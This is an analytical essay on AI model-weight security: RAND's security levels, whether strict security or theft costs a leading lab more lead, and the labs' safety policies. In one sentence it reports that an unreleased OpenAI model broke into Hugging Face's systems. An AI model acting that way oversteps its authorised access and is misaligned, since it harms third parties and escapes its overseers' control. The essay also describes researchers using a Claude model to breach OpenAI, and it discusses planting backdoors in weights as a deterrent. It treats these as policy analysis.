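# Lead lost to securing AI model weights and lead lost to their theft

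## Model weights, security levels and what it means to be ahead

An advanced AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough computer chips can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models must decide how strictly to guard these files. Strict protection means isolated networks, slower approvals and fewer people with access, which hinders the researchers building the next model. If protection is loose, a competitor could steal the weights, or an intelligence service could steal them for one. A leading company can lose part of its lead either way, and people who work on AI policy disagree about which loss is larger.

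On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the weights better and to do more work on the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no break-in prompted the decision. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make the weights harder to steal (Deutscher, 2026,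 *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). It is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

It is hard to tell how much lead Anthropic loses through this delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and by the account that Rojas quotes, Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran the delay through a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low.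 The two estimates differ partly because Amodei's is about when one model will be ready, while Lifland's is about when AI will cross certain thresholds. Still, starting a training run six weeks late clearly doesn't mean losing six weeks of lead. This case also can't show how much lead is lost to security alone, since the same six weeks also went to alignment.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

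### What the file gives a thief

Training starts with a fixed design, called the architecture, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve the model's outputs. The final numbers are the weights. They are the product of the computing time, the data and the methods the company developed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND and the standard reference on the subject, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Someone who copies the weights needs almost none of the computing time, data or methods required to reproduce them honestly.

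Model weights are ordinary data, so they can be copied. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. The owner cannot keep the weights locked away, because they have to be loaded onto machines to train the model further, study it, let staff use it and sell access to customers. Each of those settings needs its own protection.

Frontier models run to terabytes, which makes stealing one slower and easier to spot than stealing a document. This helps the defender less if the thief is patient. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes a file of about two terabytes and asks whether an attacker could get it out in under two months. Spread evenly over two months, that is about 0.4 megabytes a second, roughly the traffic of one video stream. A data centre that serves customers sends out far more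 than that all day, so the leak could be small beside the legitimate traffic.

According to RAND, a thief with the weights still needs the model's architecture and chips to run the model. The architecture is much smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret, and an expert might be able to work it out from the weights. Running the model was cheap per query even in 2024, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of a word). But running it for millions of users, or as thousands of automated researchers in parallel, takes a great many chips.

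In practice, engineers and serving software also belong on the list. A file of several terabytes does not fit in the memory of one chip, so somebody has to split the model across several chips and write or adapt the software that makes them work together. A rival laboratory that already runs large models has people who can do this, but a criminal gang probably does not. This is one reason the lead lost to a theft depends so much on who the thief is.

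Weights differ from algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how used to build models, which are found in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the weights report, explains that a stolen weight file gives immediate capability with no further research, while a stolen insight can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and talent to apply it. Insights also take up far less space. Dean's forecast compares a kilobyte of valuable secrets with the two terabytes of weights, a ratio of about two billion to one (the forecast gives "around a million", which must be a slip).

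### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the debate rate how well a company guards its weights on the scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed to stop the matching class. The figures below, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, are the upper limits for a single operation.

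| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but real access | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
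| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state intelligence services | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

Budget alone understates the step from SL3 to SL4. The attacker has ten times as much money, but also gains what only a state has: legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and tools built up over years that do not count toward the cost of any one operation. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. A laboratory at SL3 is therefore exposed to attacks that states carry out routinely. A laboratory at SL4 has to worry mainly if a state ranks the laboratory's weights among its very highest priorities, which is plausible for the leading AI companies.

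No security level guarantees protection. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of the class it is meant to stop, and the SL5 definition is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Dean is more precise, asking for a 95% chance of holding off the attacker for two months. A time limit suits the question of lead well, since weights that leak after everyone has caught up are worth little.

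Strict security here means SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to stop states. These are also the levels at which security seriously burdens research. RAND warned that SL4 already demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. At SL3, a company reduces the number of people who can touch the weights and gives everyone else access only through software that resists copying. At SL4, it isolates the stored weights, builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware, and maintains four independent layers of defence. SL5 requires a completely separate network, eight layers of defence, and software that the company has written itself or taken from an extremely reliable source. Anthropic's replacement of outside code is a step in that direction, whatever level the company is aiming for.

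The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could ever be much of a hurdle to a top-priority state operation. Strict security would add very little to SL3 if the first group is right, and may achieve very little at all if the second is. The case for accepting its drawbacks therefore depends on the truth lying somewhere between the two views.

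In 2024 RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes what an SL5 site could look like. It would be a purpose-built facility for running trained models, with strictly partitioned systems and hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. Its connectivity would be limited and its software fixed. Customers who only send questions to a finished model could perhaps work within these limits, but researchers who change their code every day would find it much harder.

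### Lead as a length of time

A lead is the number of calendar months a rival needs to reach what the leader can do today. If a company's best model can do something on 1 January that its rival's best model first manages on 1 July, the lead in January was six months. Time is a better unit than test scores because a rival might take three weeks or a year to make up ten points.

A developer's true lead is the time its rival will take to reach the developer's current position, which nobody can observe in advance. Analysts can observe how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, but the two figures are equal only if the gap stays constant. When the rival is catching up, the true lead is shorter than the backward-looking figure. Theft is the extreme case, because it can wipe out months of lead overnight without changing the record of past releases.

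Losing a month late in the race may also set a company back further than losing one early, because developers make more progress each month as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. Dean argues that a lead in models that speed up research can compound, and expects companies to guard that lead more closely for that reason.

People also use "lead" for three different gaps, and a claim about one often turns up as evidence about another.

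The gap between released models is the easiest to see, since anyone can buy access and run tests, but it reflects decisions about release as much as ability. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. During such a pause, a competitor can catch up with Anthropic's public models without gaining on the models Anthropic keeps in house.

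A lead can also be measured between unreleased models, the best that each laboratory has on its own servers. Outsiders can mostly only guess at this gap. It matters more for security than the gap between released models, because weights exist from the first day of training and a thief inside the network has good reason to take the newest. Withholding a model from customers does not by itself protect its weights from theft.

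Another gap is in the ability to build the next model, which depends on chips, data, staff and algorithmic insights. Stolen weights close only part of this gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the innovations that produced them, and a thief can also use the stolen model for research. An example with invented numbers shows why this gap should be considered separately. Suppose a rival would need nine months to match the leader's best unreleased model, and steals it instead. The gap between their best models is now zero. Four months later the leader finishes a better model, which the rival, with fewer chips and weaker methods, needs another six months to equal, so the leader is six months ahead again. The theft erased the nine-month lead for four months, then left the leader with a lead three months shorter than before.

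A research slowdown takes effect in the opposite order. It first affects the laboratory's ability to build the next model, then the models it has in house, and finally the models available to the public. Anthropic's delay did not change the models its customers were using that December.

### Ahead of whom

According to Amodei, American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all six weeks of delay turned into lost lead, a company would lose nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

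The two losses also benefit different rivals. A company that slows down alone loses ground to everyone who does not. If its domestic competitors slow down too, the domestic ranking stays the same. Something like that may have happened here, since Deutscher reports that OpenAI's leaders described a similar step with their next flagship model. Theft by a Chinese intelligence service would shorten the lead over China but leave Anthropic about where it was against OpenAI, unless the thief published the weights.

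It also matters whether the lead belongs to a company or to a country. The United States' lead over China is the lead of its best AI company. If one American company slows down to improve security, the national lead will hardly change as long as another company of about equal strength keeps going. But a theft from any company near the front would shorten the national lead. A government may therefore want more security than a company would choose, even if both agree on all the facts.

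The lead lost to strict security and the lead lost to theft should be measured against the same rival, using the same kind of gap. The loss from strict security is certain. It is the number of months by which the leader's later models are delayed because its researchers work under tighter rules, minus any delay to the rival from slowing down as well. The leader may be delayed once while it rebuilds its systems, fall further behind schedule every year because its research is permanently slower, or both. The loss from theft must be reduced to allow for the chance that no theft happens. The benefit of strict security includes only the thefts it would prevent, and only the months of lead that the rival would not have made up anyway by copying the model's public behaviour, hiring the leader's staff or doing the research itself.

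## The case that theft would cost more lead than security does

Some people who expect AI to shift the balance of power think a leading laboratory should accept a large research slowdown if that keeps its models out of a rival state's hands. They expect AI models to do much of AI research soon. Anyone who steals such a model gets the leader's current abilities and can also use the model to speed up their own research. The lead is then gone or shrinking, and a developer without a lead can't pause to check that its systems are safe. They conclude that a laboratory should make its models hard to steal before it tries to build better ones.

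Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought weight theft hardly mattered yet, because GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them, but that it would matter once a model could automate AI research. He worried most about a theft just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. China could then start its own explosion even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". He thought a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical moment, while a lead of one or two months would leave no room for safety.

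Aschenbrenner responded to the complaint that security slows research by arguing that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but the country would gain if every laboratory accepted it. In his view, the country would keep more of its lead with research at 90% speed than if China stole everything at once, which would leave it with no lead.

That comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because a 10% loss of speed can use up more than 10% of the lead. A laboratory that works at 90% speed for two years ends up about 2.4 months behind where it would have been. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and 2.4 months is a small part of such a lead. But Amodei says American companies rarely lead China by more than 6 to 12 months, and 2.4 months is 20 to 40% of that.

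Aschenbrenner also predicted that within 12 to 24 months the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to the Chinese state. That period ended in June 2026, and American companies are still ahead, but by months rather than years. Leaks could explain why the lead is so short, but so could Chinese laboratories' own research, so it's hard to say whether the forecast came true. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, the American lead has survived it. Perhaps the spies took little, or the models weren't yet worth much to a thief, which is what Aschenbrenner thought of GPT-4.

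### A lead to spend on safety

AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, says the main reason to prevent theft is to let the leading developer use its lead for safety. If a thief can immediately take models that greatly accelerate research, the developer "can't prioritize safety much without getting outraced". When AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies' published policies, the companies planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. Google DeepMind's framework recommended roughly SL4 even for when humans have almost no part in AI research.

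AI Lab Watch doesn't expect a company to fix this alone, because SL5 would slow its development and make it less competitive. Companies also can't easily agree to adopt SL5 together. A company can't easily prove its security level to outsiders, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners.

In an online discussion of the same problem, one participant worked through an example. Company X has a model that automates 90% of AI research, and at full speed it needs eight months to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Company Y has a fifth of the computing power and would take at least 12 months to build a similar model itself. If Y steals the model, X has to allow for Y reaching superintelligence in as little as five months. If Y can't steal it, X has at least 17 months, and could put more than half its computing power into safety and still finish first.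 (The five months seem to cover only one of the two steps Y needs. With both, the figures become 10 and 22 months, and X's spare time still falls from 14 months to 2.)

On the example's central estimate, though, Y needs 40 months after the theft, five times as long as X, so X is very likely to win either way. X loses its room for safety work because it can't be sure how fast Y is moving. The theft matters this much only if X is quite unwilling to risk losing.

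### Theft first, security afterwards

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a likely order of events in the same discussion. For commercial reasons, and despite the risk of theft, a company builds a model that speeds up AI research substantially, perhaps tenfold, while its security is still weak. China steals the model at once. Shortly afterwards the US government secures the laboratory, so later models are safe from theft. But China's research is now much faster, and the United States races towards AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead. If extreme security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position. The AI 2027 scenario also includes a Chinese theft that narrows the US lead.

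In this sequence the laboratory loses lead to the theft, and then strict security slows its research anyway. Aschenbrenner expected the same, and thought a sudden crackdown would slow research more than gradual tightening would. Brundage argues similarly in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security burdens companies mainly by slowing them down, but that a major incident also slows them down, only later. If the government is going to impose strict security eventually, adopting it early adds only the slowdown in the years before then. I find this a stronger argument than the 90% comparison, though it depends on the government stepping in.

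Greenblatt considered whether an unprepared laboratory would have to pause while it built its defences, which might give safety work some time. He doubted that this would happen, especially if progress is fast. He also thought the pause might come before the laboratory had the powerful models that would make the time most valuable.

Theft might also weaken the incentive to race. In a short forum post, Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone can steal any trained model, nobody profits much from training one. But if theft is impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone has a huge incentive to get there first. Greenblatt's scenario assumes that the risk of theft does little to discourage training, and so far that looks right for the leading companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal,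 2026) reports that security reviews cited by the Financial Times put both companies at or just below SL3, a level that stops criminals but not states. Both have still kept building better models.

### Stopping until the laboratories are secure

The forum post *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) takes the argument furthest. Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for America to let its laboratories push the frontier until they can resist state hackers, because the theft of an automated researcher would leave them with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment".

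Harjas relies most on the weakness of current security. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron took over two employee accounts at OpenAI. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum, combined that flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, and reached internal systems in under 72 hours (Jungco, 2026, *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*). The breach is alarming, and a state could presumably do better, but reaching internal systems does not show that an attacker could also get the weights out.

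Acting on Harjas's conclusion would take too long. AI Lab Watch has the impression, from conversations with security specialists, that reaching SL5 in much less than two years would be prohibitively expensive. If American laboratories stopped for two years and Chinese laboratories kept going at their current pace, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone well before the work was finished, without any theft. Stopping makes sense only if China stops too, or if Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that it would stall as well. Security would not prevent China from reaching AGI first "more or less on its own", a possibility that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) allows for while also arguing for guarding against espionage.

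### What cheap safety rules show about security

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would add about 1% to training costs. These rules included published safety policies, whistleblower protection and tests for dangerous abilities. Likely later demands might add another 1%. Alexander puts America's computing power at ten times China's, a lead worth one to two years, and calculates that the rules would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of that ratio, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

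Alexander thought such rules might even lengthen the American lead, partly because they encourage better security. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights. If a security measure shortens the lead by six days and theft would shorten it by six months, the measure preserves more lead than it loses, on average, once it lowers the chance of theft by more than about three percentage points.

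Tests and reports add to the cost of a training run, but strict security at SL4 or SL5 changes how researchers work every day, and Alexander's 1 to 2% doesn't include that. His estimate supports security measures that impose little burden, but it leaves open how large a burden the stricter ones would be.

### If models help only a little, or the thief lacks chips

Greenblatt's scenario depends above all on the stolen model making the thief much faster. AI Lab Watch estimates that models as useful as making every employee ten times faster would speed up a company's overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. The simplest formula that fits this estimate is

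$$\text{speed} = \text{labour}^{0.48} \times \text{computing power}^{0.52}$$

where 10 to the power 0.48 is about 3, and doubling both inputs doubles the speed. It is a rough tool, but it gives an idea of how much the thief gains.

Suppose first that models make researchers only 30% faster, which speeds up progress by about 13%. A stolen model then gives the thief the leader's present abilities plus about a month and a half of extra progress a year, so the leader's loss is mostly the lead it had on the day of the theft. If that lead was six months, a permanent 10% slowdown from security, which loses 1.2 months a year, would lose as much after five years. If the chance of theft was only one in two, the expected loss from theft is three months, and the slowdown would match it after two and a half years. The case for putting security first is much weaker under this assumption.

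AI now appears to be moving faster than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. But fast progress can also come from more chips, so this alone doesn't show how much the models contribute to it.

Now suppose the models do make staff ten times faster, but the thief has a tenth of the leader's chips, which is Alexander's ratio for China and America. Take the leader's speed before automation as 1. With equal staff, the thief's speed is about 0.3. Automated research raises the leader's speed to 3, and the stolen model raises the thief's to 0.9. Three months after the theft, the leader has made nine months of progress at the leader's old pace, and the thief has made 2.7. The thief needs another seven months to reach the leader's position, so the leader is seven months ahead again. This calculation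 still overstates the thief's speed, because the thief could also run fewer automated researchers than the leader.

If the thief has half as many chips as the leader, the lead after three months is only about 1.3 months. With equal chips it stays at zero, as Aschenbrenner feared. His argument therefore depends heavily on his forecast that China may be able to outbuild the United States in data centres. Alexander thought America's advantage was growing, but warned that a proposal to sell advanced American chips to China would cut it to about two to one. Such sales would make a later theft far more damaging. Anthropic also emphasised chips in a May 2026 policy paper. It thought America could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping evasion of export controls and the copying of models through their outputs.

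Those who would put security first can reply that an insecure laboratory will suffer more than one theft. If a thief steals each new model, its models are never further behind the laboratory's than the time since the last theft, however few chips it has. Counting only one theft therefore understates the danger of leaving a laboratory insecure.

AI Lab Watch's argument also depends on the protected lead being long enough to make a difference to safety. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He thinks it therefore probably requires an international agreement. Months of lead would still help in negotiating one, as Greenblatt suggests. They would also help if talks failed, because Lifland's fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China, and a longer lead allows a slower pace.

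Finally, this case depends on the security working. Aschenbrenner quotes a security specialist's estimate that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably take the weights if that were its top priority, and that it would more or less require a government project to bring the chance down to single digits. A company that tightened security on its own could therefore slow its research and still have its weights stolen.

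## The case that state-proof security costs more lead than it saves

Critics of strict security argue that no company can keep its weights from a top intelligence service, or that a company could do so only by slowing its research so much that it would lose more lead than a thief could take. If the first claim is right, a company should stop pursuing state-proof security and plan for theft. If only the second is right, such security becomes worthwhile once someone finds a method that slows research less or competitors accept the same slowdown. Critics often make both claims at once, and their evidence usually supports the second better than the first.

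### Whether anyone can keep out a top state

The best-known statement of this case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. It calls security against a superpower "implausible" and proposes that companies guard instead against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who might release weights out of conviction. That level of security is about SL3 on RAND's scale, close to where the reviews cited by the Financial Times already put OpenAI and Anthropic.

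Hendrycks and colleagues argue that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would struggle to pass government vetting. If a company dismissed all these people, they would take their skills abroad, and the company would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such measures to be "ineffective" as well as self-destructive, but they don't estimate how often a state would still get through. They mostly describe what a company would lose by trying, so their argument does more to show that state-proof security would be damaging than that it is impossible.

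They also worry that weights that could help someone build a biological weapon might become public. Nobody could then recall them, and terrorists are far more likely than a rival superpower to use them that way. That is a good reason to secure weights against terrorists first. But a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead even if no terrorist got the weights, so someone concerned about lead can accept this argument and still want SL4.

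Their last reason depends on a theory of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. According to this theory, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres, and fear of sabotage deters every state from trying. They think superpower-proof security would then raise the risk of escalation. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that, for this deterrence to work, security must be strong enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it. They are unsure that this would be stable. That level of security would also be very hard to arrange, since a spy with enough access to ruin a training run may well have enough to copy the weights. The argument about staff and years of work does not depend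 on the deterrence theory.

Greenblatt, who described the theft scenario above, wants much more security than this. In an online exchange, Greenblatt argued that a laboratory whose AI speeds up AI research tenfold needs SL5 for its weights. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt said, it would need the same level of security to protect its algorithmic secrets and to stop outsiders from secretly running its models on the laboratory's machines. By state-proof, Greenblatt meant that a cyberattack among China's top three priorities for the year would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years.

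The commenter jbash, who used to work in formal security, answered that fully state-proof security does not exist. At first, jbash misunderstood Greenblatt to mean the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state, on a par with its survival, and saw no defence against that except not creating the weights. After Greenblatt explained, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use for two years. jbash also thought RAND's measures do not cover several standard spying techniques. More generally, jbash distrusted security levels because they tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its rules, and the rules may have gaps.

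Two years is a much longer test than the one in Dean's forecast, which requires only a 95% chance of stopping the attacker for two months. If the risk stays constant, a defence that just meets Dean's standard has an 86% chance of lasting six months and a 54% chance of lasting two years. jbash could fairly call that a failure. But with an American lead of 6 to 12 months, two-year-old weights are worth little to China, and the same defence would protect most models while they are most worth stealing. The laboratory would still face roughly even odds of losing at least one model while it is still up to date within those two years.

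### What the measures would do to a laboratory

jbash also made the claim about price, and put it more strongly than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The security a leading laboratory would need, "if it's possible, would basically shut them down", and the laboratory would then be giving up its position to whoever did without. jbash thought no company would ever accept two of RAND's requirements, a completely isolated network and tight control over outside software and hardware. In jbash's experience, people ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the only measure that would provide it, adopt something far weaker and pretend that it is equivalent.

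This testimony deserves some weight because jbash has seen such projects fail, but jbash gave no figure for the slowdown. A 10% slowdown and a near-total halt would support very different conclusions about lead.

Anthropic has since begun replacing outside software with its own code, one of the things jbash thought nobody would do. It is also moving towards compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the information their task needs. Since July 2026 it has promised its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Both steps fall far short of a completely isolated network, but they suggest that companies can tighten security gradually while they keep building models.

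The objection about foreign staff is also weaker for weights than for know-how. The controls Anthropic (2026) has published include research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and temporary access that a colleague must approve. Such controls let a company restrict access to the weights without dismissing anyone because of their nationality, but they can't restrict the ideas in its researchers' heads.

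When another participant asked what would work better, jbash leaned towards preparing for the aftermath of a theft, but expected companies to resist this too, because they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could prepare by announcing that it has planted hidden backdoors in its weights, which might make a thief who used the weights vulnerable to attack. The announcement could even be a bluff. Limiting the thief's access to chips would probably be more effective than this tactic.

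### Why a company hesitates to act alone

Even security that a company can afford can leave it worse off. In an invented case, laboratory A is three months ahead of laboratory B, and B is six months ahead of China. Strict security always prevents theft but slows research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year. After one year, a Chinese intelligence service steals the best model it can reach, and has the chips and staff to use that model.

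| Who adopts strict security | A's lead over B after a year | US lead over China before the theft | US lead over China after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 months | 9 months | None |
| A only | 1.8 months | 7.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Both | About 3 months | 7.8 months | 7.8 months, as the theft fails |

If A alone adopts strict security, the country is better off after the theft, because China gets only B's model. But A has given up 1.2 months of its lead over B. After two and a half years that lead would be gone, and China could get an equally good model by stealing B's. The country keeps far more of its lead if both laboratories adopt strict security, but each can then gain 1.2 months a year on the other by quietly relaxing its rules.

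Falling behind a domestic competitor is expensive because a model earns most when it is new. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who says companies recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on the market. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink. If a model earns a steady income for six months before a competitor overtakes it, releasing it six weeks late loses the company nearly a quarter of that income and leaves it less to spend on chips for its next model.

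Ball was writing about governments holding back finished models. That hurts a company more than a research slowdown of the same length, because the company has already paid for the finished model, while slower research also postpones some of the spending. If security delays every competitor equally, the six months start and end later, and the company loses much less.

### What the companies' safety policies allow

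In 2025 the leading American developers all left themselves room to adopt weaker safeguards if their competitors did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, nevertheless told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

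OpenAI would have trouble using this clause to justify weaker protection of its weights, because rigorous confirmation would be hard to get. Anyone can test whether a competitor's chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, but outsiders can't easily see how well the competitor guards its files. OpenAI also may not keep the framework that contains the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by August. The rewrite came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

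In the 2025 wording of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that adopting them would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

Anthropic has changed the text of its policy the most. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By 2025 the policy promised to protect models that dramatically accelerate AI research from theft by states. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, but would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the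 US government to regulate.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

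Anthropic recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research make a strong case that even a team backed by a top-tier state couldn't do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It thinks this would probably take security at about RAND's SL4, one level below what Greenblatt wanted. This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic won't promise to follow unilaterally. For its own security, it plans to fund ambitious research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. The plan doesn't specify a RAND level.

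Anthropic promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then match those measures, and delay until it can. The policy doesn't promise a delay if competitors are close behind and poorly protected, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing. Amodei's description of American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" suggests that this is the most likely case.

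In 2025 Anthropic promised strict safeguards unless competitors undercut them, but now it promises them only if it is well ahead or its competitors have them too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic employee's personal views, plays down the change, pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is true, but competitors can no longer expect Anthropic to hold back by default, as they could under the old policy.

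The policies show that the companies take the competitive trap seriously, but not how much lead a company would lose by acting alone. A company that wants to move fast also has an obvious reason to emphasise what its competitors might do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down without being legally required to. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November, and Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Competition evidently allows pauses of some weeks. A permanent 10% slowdown would lose about as much time as a five-week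 pause every year.

### Delaying a theft that nobody can prevent

Supporters of stronger security can accept that a determined state will eventually get in and still argue that delaying it matters. Suppose a state needs three months to prepare each theft of a laboratory's newest model. Its best copy is then a month and a half old on average. If better defences stretch the preparation to a year, the average age rises to six months, even though every theft still succeeds. A state can shorten the wait by running several operations at once, but each takes people and money away from other targets, and no state can run more than a few top-priority operations a year.

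This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of it, since they want companies to be much harder to rob than an ordinary business. The remaining dispute is over whether to go from SL3 to SL4 and beyond, where the burden on research grows quickly. If SL4 makes a theft take a year instead of three months and slows research only modestly, it probably saves lead even though the theft eventually succeeds. It doesn't save lead if it nearly stops research, as jbash expects the full set of measures to do.

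### One rule for every American laboratory

The familiar solution to the trap between laboratories A and B is to bind both of them. Aschenbrenner wanted every American laboratory to accept the same slowdown for this reason in *Lock Down the Labs*. OpenAI now supports at least the general idea. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require frontier developers, and the firms that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. Amodei proposes legislation built on five principles, including outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development, but weight security is not among them.

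A rule works only if each company believes the others are obeying it. Amodei's proposals include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They might also be able to confirm that a company's security is as strict as it claims, although each one would be another person with access whom a spy could recruit.

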